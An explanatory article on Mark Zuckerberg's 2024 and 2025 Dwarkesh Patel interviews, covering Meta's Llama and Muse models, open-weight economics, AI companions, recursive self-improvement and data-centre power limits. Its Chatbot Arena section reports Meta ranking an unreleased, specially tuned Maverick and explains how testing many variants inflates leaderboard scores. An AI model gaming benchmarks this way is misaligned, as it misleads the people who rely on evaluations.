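# Mark Zuckerberg's Dwarkesh Patel interviews on Llama, open weights and AGI (2024 and 2025)

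## What are the two interviews, and why did Zuckerberg want Meta to build AGI?

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He has given two long interviews about artificial intelligence to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel published the first on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released its Llama 3 language models, and the second on 29 April 2025, a little over three weeks after the first Llama 4 models came out. On the day of the second interview's release, Meta also held LlamaCon, a conference for developers, and launched a stand-alone app for its assistant, Meta AI. The two transcripts, Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) and *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), also cover Roman emperors and cattle ranching, but most of the discussion is about Meta's AI models, which cost billions of dollars and which Meta let anyone download.

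A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing those numbers. Anyone can then download the model for free, run it on their own equipment and modify it, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", although Llama's licence set conditions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or a paid interface.

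People who hold a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, either to add a skill or to remove a safeguard. They can also distil it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Both techniques come up repeatedly in the interviews. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025, without citing a measurement, that distillation could capture "probably 90 or 95%" of a big model's intelligence at a tenth of the size.

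### The models Meta released and the ones it promised

In April 2024 Meta released two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while a third with 405 billion was still in training. Zuckerberg said the 70B model scored around 82 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the unfinished 405B model around 85. He was as pleased with the 8B model, which he called nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, and he corrected Patel for later saying it was better.

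Meta trained the 70B model on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Zuckerberg had expected the gains to level off, but the model was still improving when Meta stopped training it to free up chips for testing ideas for Llama 4. Patel pointed out that Meta had already used more data than the amount that makes the best use of a training budget. The extra training made sense for a company with so many users, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less each time it answers.

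Llama 4 switched to a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. Maverick and the smaller Scout take in images as well as text. Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, had more than 2 trillion parameters by Zuckerberg's account and "nearly two trillion" by Meta's. Meta used it as a teacher model to distill Maverick, and Zuckerberg expected other developers to distill models from it too, because few of them could run anything so large.

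| Model | Parameters | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 8 billion; 70 billion | Released 18 April 2024 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | Released July 2024, as part of Llama 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion (17 billion active) | Released 5 April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17 billion active) | Released 5 April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | About 2 trillion (288 billion active) | Previewed, never released |
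| "Little Llama" | About 8 billion | Never released |
| Llama 4 reasoning model | Not given | Never released |

Meta kept the promises Zuckerberg made in 2024 but not those he made in 2025. He said that Meta had announced four Llama 4 models, which heise online's *Llama 4* lists as Scout, Maverick, Behemoth and a reasoning model. He also promised "Little Llama", due "probably over the next few months". Behemoth was the first to be delayed. Within three weeks of the interview, Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and that its launch, once planned for June, had moved to "fall or later". By July, Analytics India Magazine thought a release unlikely soon. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical survey from January, still counts only Scout and Maverick as releases. Meta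 never released the reasoning model under the Llama name either. Kahn describes Muse Spark, the closed model that replaced Llama in April 2026, as the company's first reasoning model.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Llama 4 had a poor reputation by the time of the second interview, and Patel raised this early. Llama 4 Maverick trailed models in its class from OpenAI and Google on several major benchmarks, and it ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena) is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model.

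Zuckerberg answered that such rankings often measure things ordinary users do not care about, and that many are "quite easily gameable". He said that optimising for them had misled Meta, so the company now went by what people valued in Meta AI. As an example, he said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", but the version Meta released had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

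He left out that Meta had already put such a version on the leaderboard and advertised the result. Meta's announcement of 5 April cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. A careful reader could have noticed this wording, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. LMArena's operators objected within days. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, they wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to please human voters. They added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules. The 35th place that Patel quoted was the public version's ranking.

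Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month, found that the tuned Maverick had company. They counted 27 anonymous Meta models under private test on the Arena in March 2025, or 43 with those on its separate leaderboard for vision. A provider that tests many variants and publishes only the best gains an advantage even if none of them is really better, because every score contains some luck. If N variants of equal underlying quality receive scores s₁ to s_N, then on average the highest score exceeds any single one:

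E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k], for N of two or more.

The team tried this on the live leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so they cannot tell how much Meta gained. The Arena's operators called the criticism misleading, saying they publish scores only for models that providers release. That defence is weak in Maverick's case, because the score Meta advertised came from a model it had not released.

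The plainest admission came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had no reason to protect Meta, but Kahn also reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions. Meta's conduct is some of the best evidence that Zuckerberg was right about the leaderboard being easy to game. Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions themselves, which Meta denied and LeCun's remarks do not address.

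### From a research lab to general intelligence

In the first interview, Patel asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become a priority for a social media company. Zuckerberg began his answer with the founding of Facebook AI Research about ten years earlier. Meta expected the lab's search for general intelligence to produce inventions that would improve everything else the company made, and did not build the lab around a particular product. After ChatGPT and the first good image generators appeared, Meta set up a second group to build large models and put them into its apps.

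Meta had the chips for this partly by accident. When Instagram's video feed, Reels, began to recommend clips from accounts users didn't follow, Meta ran short of the processors it needed to catch up with TikTok. Zuckerberg ordered enough for Reels, then doubled the order in case Meta needed them for something he could not yet foresee. He told Patel he had expected that use to involve large models, though probably for recommending content.

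The new group did not set out to build AGI. Meta's uses for AI were mostly social, such as helping creators talk to their followers and businesses sell things and answer complaints. Zuckerberg said it was not clear at first that any of this needed "full AGI", but two discoveries changed his mind.

One reason concerned code. Meta had given programming little weight in Llama 2 because it expected few coding questions in WhatsApp. Over the following 18 months, it found that training on code made a model more rigorous on other subjects, so it trained Llama 3 on a lot of code. The other reason was that business agents need to reason. A customer often does not know exactly what to ask for, so the agent has to work out the person's goal and pursue it over several exchanges. Zuckerberg said that if a rival made good progress on reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, "then our product is lame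 compared to what other people are building". Meta therefore concluded that "we've got to solve general intelligence" and raised its investment.

Zuckerberg's argument is commercial and defensive. Curing diseases and advancing science come up in both interviews as benefits, but by his account he made the decision because he feared having the worse product. His examples also support less than he concluded from them. They show that a good sales agent must reason over several steps, which is far short of doing most of what people can do mentally.

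The gap looks smaller given what Zuckerberg means by AGI. Patel asked whether some future version, "Llama-10", would replace the programmers in Meta's building. Zuckerberg doubted that replacing people was the right description, and would not name a point at which a model becomes generally intelligent. "I don't think AGI is one thing," he said. People have different skills, so there is no single human level for a machine to reach, and he expected AI to pass people at most skills one after another. On this view a company builds AGI by adding capabilities, such as images, then video, three-dimensional scenes, reasoning and memory, and it can start with the ones its products need. He was especially keen on reading emotions and facial expressions, which he thought the industry neglected and to which he said the human brain devotes a great deal of its capacity. But this definition provides no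 test of whether anyone has succeeded. By 2025 he was speaking of "general intelligence, superintelligence, whatever you call it".

He also resisted the idea that such a system would be a new kind of being. When Patel asked whether the arrival of AI might rank with the evolution of humans, Zuckerberg replied that people have often believed something about them was unique and then had to give up the belief, as when they learned that the earth was not the centre of the universe. He said intelligence may be another such case. In current systems it seemed to him "pretty separated from consciousness, agency, and things like that", although people tend to assume that it is tied to life. He thought this separation made it such a valuable tool. He added that nobody has a clear enough definition of consciousness to settle the matter.

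Agency is the weak part of that list. In the same conversation, he predicted that Meta's assistant would go beyond answering questions and carry out complicated tasks on its own. Meta was therefore planning to build a system with agency in at least a thin sense, even if it lacked an inner life.

### Assistants, companions and work

By the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg's plan was more specific. He told Patel that the leading labs had the same goal but were specialising in different areas, Anthropic in coding and OpenAI lately in reasoning. Meta wanted to build what he guessed people would use most, an assistant that is quick, natural to talk to and available all day, first on the phone and eventually in glasses. Almost a billion people a month were already using Meta AI, most of them through WhatsApp. The new Meta AI app included a demonstration of "full-duplex" voice, in which both sides can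 speak and listen at once, as in a phone call. Meta would personalise the assistant using what it already knew about a user's interests and social connections, along with the user's earlier conversations with the assistant.

Zuckerberg also defended Llama 4 on the grounds of speed. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and he thought people using a consumer app would rather have a generally good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one. That may be true of many questions, but it is in tension with his 2024 argument that a rival's progress on reasoning would leave Meta with a lame product. By April 2025, Meta's rivals had released reasoning models and Meta had not.

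The conversation then moved from assistants to companions. Zuckerberg said people were already using Meta AI to rehearse difficult conversations with a girlfriend or a boss, and he expected such uses to deepen as the AI got to know them. The virtual therapists and girlfriends of 2025 were little more than a picture on a screen. Meta was working on lifelike avatars that could gesture and would allow an "always-on video chat" with an AI. He thought such companions would probably not replace in-person friendships, because many people have too few of those. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15.

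The remark spread widely and reflected poorly on him. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, transcribed the clip, in which he hedges more than in Patel's edited text ("I think it's like 15 friends or something, right?"), and complained that he never said where the numbers came from. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, looked for the source, and the closest match it found was a commissioned study. The figures should count as unsourced. The remark also conflates how many friends people have with how satisfied and close they feel, which researchers treat separately, as *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and Holmstrom, 2024) did in its survey measures. Somebody with three friends may want more time with them rather than more friends. Even if people were shown to want 15 friends, that would not show that software can substitute for the missing ones.

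Patel worried about self-control. He had tried Orion, Meta's prototype augmented-reality glasses, and in one of the showpiece demonstrations he sat at a breakfast table while Reels scrolled at the edge of his vision. He suggested that if an AI girlfriend were sitting across the table too, nothing would stop people from "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". The phrase comes from machine learning, where a system hacks its reward by scoring well without doing the task its designers intended. Patel meant that a product can satisfy the impulses people act on while leaving them worse off. He called himself fairly libertarian about such things, but he doubted that heavy TikTok users would say they were happy with the hours they spend on it.

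Zuckerberg's guiding principle in product design was that "people are smart" and know what is valuable in their lives. When a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user thinks it valuable, he said, the user is usually right and the designer has not yet understood why. Ruling things out in advance therefore means losing something valuable. He granted that bad things occasionally happen in a product and that a company should design to keep them rare. The breakfast-table demonstration was only meant to show multitasking. He agreed that nobody would want things competing for their attention all day, and said the glasses should first of all "get out of the way".

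Zuckerberg did not answer the point about TikTok. Patel had described people who keep using a product but would not defend the time they spend on it, and the principle of trusting users leaves open whether to trust their behaviour or their regret. Zuckerberg had said earlier in the interview that Meta judges its models both by what people report and by what they actually do, their "revealed preferences". Compulsive use would look like success on the second measure. The principle also does not cover children, whom few people would trust to know what is good for them in this way. 404 Media noted that Meta had by then closed AI Studio, its tool for making AI characters, to minors.

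Zuckerberg was just as optimistic about jobs, and used customer support as his example. Nearly three and a half billion people use Meta's services every day, and the company has never seriously considered letting them phone for help, because staffing the lines would cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year. If AI could handle 90% of the calls and pass the rest to a person, the service would cost a tenth as much and might become worth offering, and Meta would end up hiring more support workers than it has now. He thought technology usually has this effect, removing most of the work in a task but increasing demand so much that employment rises. His argument works for Meta because it starts with no phone support. A company that already pays people to answer every call would need about ten times as many calls to keep them all employed.

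## Why did Meta give away costly models, and when would it stop?

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would publish the weights of a model that had cost $10 billion, if tests had shown it to be safe even after outsiders fine-tuned it. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. When Patel pointed out that Meta would be giving away $10 billion of research, Zuckerberg replied that the company would have to evaluate that as time went on. The policy was therefore conditional from the start, and he justified it largely by what Meta stood to gain.

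### The commercial case

Zuckerberg's main precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Many companies could design a server, he said, but the industry standardised on Meta's design and suppliers built their production around it. Volumes rose, prices fell for everyone, and Meta saved billions of dollars. Meta does not publish the code for products such as Instagram, but he expected language models to be more like infrastructure, such as databases and caching systems, which outside programmers might help to improve. He thought Meta's apps would remain so distinctive that sharing the model underneath them "won't really matter".

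The comparison with servers is imperfect. Meta buys servers, so it gains when other buyers push volumes up and prices down. But it does not buy copies of its own model, so any saving has to come from outsiders who work out how to run the model more cheaply, or from chip makers and programmers who tune their products to it. In 2025 Patel raised a related doubt, saying that a developer who builds software around a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek can easily switch to Llama 4, and that Llama itself had changed its architecture between generations. Zuckerberg replied that models carry their makers' values. That is a reason to care whose model becomes the standard, but it does not show that developers will stick to one.

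Zuckerberg also said that Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps $100 billion or more, and that outsiders might find ways to do the work 10% more efficiently. On $100 billion, that would save $10 billion, the whole cost of Patel's hypothetical model. But if Meta needs the model for its own products, it pays for the training whether or not it publishes the weights, so the saving does not mean that the model has paid for itself.

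Let T be the training cost and C the cost of running the model. Let s be the share of C that outsiders' improvements save, F the sales Meta forgoes by not charging for access, and R the harm Meta suffers because rivals use the model. Leaving aside what the model earns inside Meta's own products, which is the same in both cases, Meta's position is:

closed: F − T − C

open: −T − (1 − s)C − R

gain from opening: sC − F − R

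The training cost does not affect the choice. If C is $100 billion and s is 10%, opening the model pays as long as forgone sales and help to rivals total less than $10 billion. If Meta could have sold access for $4 billion and rivals' use of the model cost it another $3 billion, opening would leave it $3 billion better off. If it could have sold access for $12 billion, opening would be a mistake. Zuckerberg thought the help to rivals was small because other competitive models were available, so Meta was not giving away "some kind of crazy advantage".

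The 10% was only an illustration. Applying it to the full $100 billion also overstates the saving, since part of that money pays for training, which cheaper ways of running a finished model don't reduce. Zuckerberg did tell Patel that Meta probably uses much more of its computing power to run models, relative to training them, than most AI companies do, because it serves so many people. A later example suggests that saving 10% might be hard. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that custom low-level code sped up individual operations by as much as 3.95 times. On one AMD chip, the whole system ran only 3% faster.

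Zuckerberg's other argument was about control. Apple and Google act as gatekeepers for mobile apps and take a share of the money, but he was more upset that Apple had several times refused to let Meta launch a feature. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over everyone who builds on them. This is a good reason for Meta to train its own model but a weaker reason to publish it, since a closed model would free Meta from other companies' rules just as well. Publishing the weights frees other developers too, but Meta benefits from that only if they improve the model or the tools around it. Zuckerberg expected them to, partly because they could do little fine-tuning on the biggest closed models.

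### The two reasons to stop

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he had not committed to "releasing every single thing that we do" and described two developments that could change his mind.

One reason Meta would stop releasing its models was a qualitative change in what a model could do that made releasing it irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract and said it depended on which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. That standard depends on whether safeguards still work once anyone can fine-tune the model.

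The other was commercial. "Maybe the model ends up being more of the product itself," he said. Opening it would then become "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. Forgone sales in the formula above would grow, because when customers pay for the model itself rather than for an app built around it, publishing the weights lets any hosting company sell them the same thing. He did not think Meta was "in that zone" yet.

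He gave no threshold for either, so nobody outside Meta could tell how close the company was to stopping. He also thought outsiders underestimated his commitment. Recalling the classics he read as a teenager, he said that Romans before Augustus understood peace only as the interval before the next attack, and that investors similarly assumed open source was a temporary phase before Meta made things proprietary. Two years later Meta replaced Llama with a closed model.

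### Licences, control and the Android worry

By the second interview, OpenAI had announced its own open model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mocked Llama's licence. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. As Patel noted, it also requires apps to display "built with Llama" and developers to start the names of any models they train using Llama with "Llama". DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Patel asked whether Meta's should be less onerous.

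Zuckerberg replied that Meta had spent many billions of dollars and done much to show that open models could be safe and competitive. He said the user limit was meant for cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would resell Llama and could easily afford to negotiate. In 2024 he had said that Meta already had deals with nearly all the major cloud companies for Llama 2, and that he wanted a share of their revenue, though he did not know how significant it would be. In 2025 he said that complaints had so far come from "open-source purists", and that no company had told Meta it was avoiding Llama because of the limit. Meta would reconsider, he said, if developers started to leave over the licence.

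This is a fair defence of charging resellers. But the limit is based on how many users a company has, whether or not it resells the model, so it would also apply to a company such as Apple, which Zuckerberg mentioned by name, even if Apple wanted Llama only for its own devices. The limit lets Meta recover some of the forgone sales and avoid helping its largest rivals for free.

Patel then asked whether Meta might stop building Llama and use other companies' open models. Zuckerberg answered that none of them was exactly what Meta wanted. Meta could fine-tune someone else's model, but it would still have to accept the architecture and size, which affect how quickly the model answers and what it costs to run. Meta had sized Scout and Maverick to fit on a single host machine and to respond fast enough for voice conversations. For internal tools, however, he said Meta's teams should use Anthropic's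 Claude if they found it better for a particular job. His answer supports the worked example's assumption that Meta would pay for training anyway, but it would apply equally if Meta kept the model closed.

Zuckerberg was "a little more worried" about what other companies would do if Meta stopped opening its models. He said Android began as an open system, has become more and more closed, and has no real open-source alternative. He suspected that other developers were opening models only to compete with Meta. They had kept theirs closed before Llama and might do so again.

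Meta later paused its open releases for about 16 months after Llama 4, and open development continued without it, mostly in China. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that beat the best Western ones, excluding two American models announced that same week in October. Zuckerberg was therefore wrong to fear a general retreat, though his worry fits American companies better. Lambert, who tracks open models, describes their best open releases before October 2026 as "largely irrelevant" to people who needed top performance. Some developers that still release open models have also added their own conditions, including a share of revenue from companies that resell access.

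Zuckerberg had also predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as the most used in 2025, and in April of that year he told Patel that this was "generally on track". He gave no figures and did not say whether he was counting downloads, users or the amount of text processed. His later wording suggests that it had not happened. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, he wrote that open models "will make up a large percent of global AI use", which is a weaker claim and still a forecast. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) names two rivals to Meta's new assistant, both of them closed.

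### From Llama to Muse

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Separate permission needed above 700 million users |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Proprietary |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed until October | Standard price $1.25 per million tokens in, $4.25 out |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at release | Meta would not say whether it would open the weights |
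| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed | Paid interface or coding tool; Full for subscribers only |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License |

The first sign of a change came in July 2025, three months after the second interview, when Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. This restated his 2024 point about dangerous capabilities, but in general terms and before Meta had a model with such capabilities.

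Muse Spark followed on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) notes that it was proprietary, but that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family. In May Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called Spark "not suitable for open sourcing", which could mean that it was too dangerous to release or too commercially valuable to give away.

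Meta was meanwhile turning its models into products it could sell. On 5 August it launched Muse Code, a coding agent that ran on Muse Spark 1.2, and charged for it by the token (Gizchina, *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut*, 2026). Five days later, in his August essay, Zuckerberg pledged that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He began the pledge with "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which implies that the company had paused releases because it was reorganising. He had not mentioned that possible reason for a pause to Patel. He also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, so he would no longer be the only one judging whether a model's capabilities were dangerous.

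Muse Glimmer came out the same month. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) reports that it has 30 billion parameters and that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark for tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own. Its standard Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use with few conditions. According to Lambert, Wang said at the time that Meta was also preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open the next version, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are frontier models. Opening its best models would therefore bring Meta little regulatory relief.

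In October, Meta released its strongest models, which are closed, and an older open-weight model three days apart. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls Wonder and Wonder Full "our most capable models". Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, reports that Meta was working harder to earn income from subscriptions in addition to advertising. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, and cites Wang on security and performance.

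Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers connected together. Meta said it wanted people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, and wanted everyone to have "access to the best models". The second reason is hard to take literally, since Meta gave it three days after Wonder. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as the one Meta had been selling since August. Before releasing the weights, Meta gave the model extra safety training, which Lambert estimates lowered its score on a broad index of benchmarks by one point.

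The new licence is stricter than Llama's. Lambert writes that any company making more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement before it can use the model in a product. That is $240 million a year, a level many mid-sized companies reach. Zuckerberg had defended Llama's limit by saying it affected only huge companies similar in size to Meta, but the new limit also affects much smaller ones. Products must also display "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's rules on acceptable use. Internal research and applications are free.

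Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can legally train other models on those outputs. In August Zuckerberg had written that it was important to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe", and he had told Patel that distillation was one of the main attractions of open models. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

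Of the two reasons for stopping that Zuckerberg gave in 2024, the commercial one fits this record better. Meta began charging for its models in the same period that it kept the best ones closed. The timing of Muse Spark Open also suggests a commercial motive. Meta published the weights ten weeks after it started selling version 1.2, when it had newer models to sell and little to lose by giving the old one away. Zuckerberg's August essay helps explain the delay, since it says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Safety may also have played a part, since Wang mentioned security and the delay left time for the extra training. If Spark was too dangerous to open in May, Meta believed it had fixed the problem by October.

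How much Meta can charge for a closed model depends on how good the free alternatives are. In 2025 Patel had the impression that the gap between the best open and closed models was widening. By October 2026 American open models were catching up with Chinese ones, and Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and another new American model had roughly halved the gap. He called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, but still placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Chinese open models released in July and August. Developers could therefore already download something better than Muse Spark 1.2, which limited what Meta could charge for its own model and meant it would lose less revenue by giving that model away.

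## Did he think AI could improve itself suddenly, and what would slow it?

An intelligence explosion, also called a fast takeoff or recursive self-improvement, is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves it. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that he did not think "the runaway case" was particularly likely. In 2025 he found the argument for it "pretty compelling" but still expected the physical world to slow it. By August 2026 he was writing about how to divide computing power once AI could improve itself.

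Patel first raised the idea through synthetic data, training material that a model writes itself. Developers could keep a model's best chains of reasoning, train it on them and repeat, making the model smarter over months or years. Zuckerberg agreed that this could work, within the limits of the model's architecture. But he did not expect a model with 8 billion parameters to catch up with one of several hundred billion whose design included newer research. He also expected chips and energy to limit how big models could get. He thought these physical constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared, and that "we'll have time to acclimate a bit".

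### Energy before money

Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the shortage of AI chips was easing. For several years, even companies with plenty of money had been unable to buy as many as they wanted, and now companies were considering enormous investments. He expected them to run short of energy before further spending stopped being worthwhile. Large power plants need permits from heavily regulated government bodies, and transmission lines have to cross private or public land. "You're talking about many years of lead time," he said.

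Patel asked whether the problem was a shortage of money, and whether $1 trillion would solve it. Zuckerberg thought the problem was time. He said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Many data centres then drew 50 or 100 megawatts, and a big one might draw 150. Nobody had built a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre. He compared that to a sizeable nuclear power plant used only to train a model. He said it would happen eventually, but "it's not going to be next year". Meta expected to have 350,000 AI chips by the end of 2024, but its two largest training clusters had only about 22,000 to 24,000 each.

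Patel suggested spreading training across several sites. Zuckerberg thought it was an open question how well that would work, but he said much of what people call training might in future consist of running models to produce synthetic data. Separate sites can do that without synchronizing, so the size of any single site would matter less.

### The first gigawatt sites

Zuckerberg was right that a gigawatt site was more than a year away. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that a site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, reached 910 megawatts of IT power (the capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling) in late March 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* adds about 20% for cooling and other overheads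 at companies such as Amazon. That gives a total of about 1.1 gigawatts, just under two years after the 2024 interview.

The date is approximate, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Companies' own announcements can be off by much more. Elon Musk announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" on 17 January 2026 (post reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 239 megawatts of IT power that month.

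| Site | Used by | IT power, late November 2026 | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in early 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 1,022 MW in July 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Under construction | 2,064 MW in late 2029 |

The current figures come from Epoch AI's ranking, and the projections come from its pages on each site, including *Meta Hyperion*. Zuckerberg had in mind a gigawatt used to train a single model. These figures do not show that anyone has done this yet, because a site may not devote all its power to one training run.

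He was too pessimistic about how long the power would take. Work at New Carlisle began in February 2024, two months before he spoke to Patel, and the site reached a gigawatt of total power in about 25 months. Colossus 2 went from bare land to 946 megawatts of IT power in less than 16 months. Its owner installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where Epoch AI suspects it could get faster approval. A company that generates its own power does not have to wait for a new transmission line.

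Meta is doing the same in Ohio, more slowly. *Inside Prometheus*, by Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), describes a site that two years earlier was an ordinary data centre handling web traffic. Its first phase, now complete, trained the Muse models, including Muse Wonder. The site has hundreds of thousands of AI chips and should eventually have about a million. Meta calls Prometheus "gigawatt-scale", but in *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI does not expect the site's IT power to pass a gigawatt until July 2028. Its total power, including cooling, would probably pass a gigawatt in 2027.

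A lack of power has delayed this site. Twelve of its tent-like halls looked finished at the end of August 2026 but stood idle because the gas plants meant to supply them were not running. Epoch AI expected six of the halls to start up by the end of November. The other six depend on a plant due in 2028. The first two gas plants are rated at 400 megawatts combined, according to the energy data company Cleanview.

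Money has also become tight. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the whole year. Its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Operating profit also fell, but because of a $10 billion settlement over young people's safety. Meta said it would shift investment from its virtual reality business to AI and create a new class of stock. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) adds that, according to a filing to shareholders, Meta might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

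So far energy has been the tighter limit, at least in Ohio, as Zuckerberg predicted. Money may become the tighter limit at the next site. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives Hyperion's planned size as 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, chips included. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost $220 billion, well above Meta's capital budget for 2026. Construction also takes time, even where money and permits are available. Collins (2026), in *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*, reports that Meta's planned one-gigawatt site in Alberta will take two to three years to build.

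### Automating the researchers

In 2025 Patel made a stronger case for an intelligence explosion, an argument he attributed to the leading labs. Once AI can do all the work of a software engineer and an AI researcher, a lab can run millions of copies, which might repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months instead of years. The first lab to automate its engineers would therefore reach superintelligence first.

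"I personally think that's pretty compelling," Zuckerberg said. "That's why we have a big coding effort too." Meta was building coding and research agents specifically to advance Llama, and connecting them to its internal tools. Patel asked why Meta was working on personal assistants instead of getting to superintelligence first and dealing with everything else later. Zuckerberg answered that software was only one part of the process. "Solve one bottleneck, you get another bottleneck," he said of engineering in general.

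Several of the bottlenecks he described were physical. Nvidia needs time to make each new generation of chips stable, and then a company has to work out the networking, put up the building and find the energy. Lee and colleagues give an idea of the stability problem. Meta's training of Muse Wonder was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Problems like these slow a lab down but don't stop it. Meta still kept "goodput", roughly the share of a run that goes to useful work, above 85% in the main phase of training.

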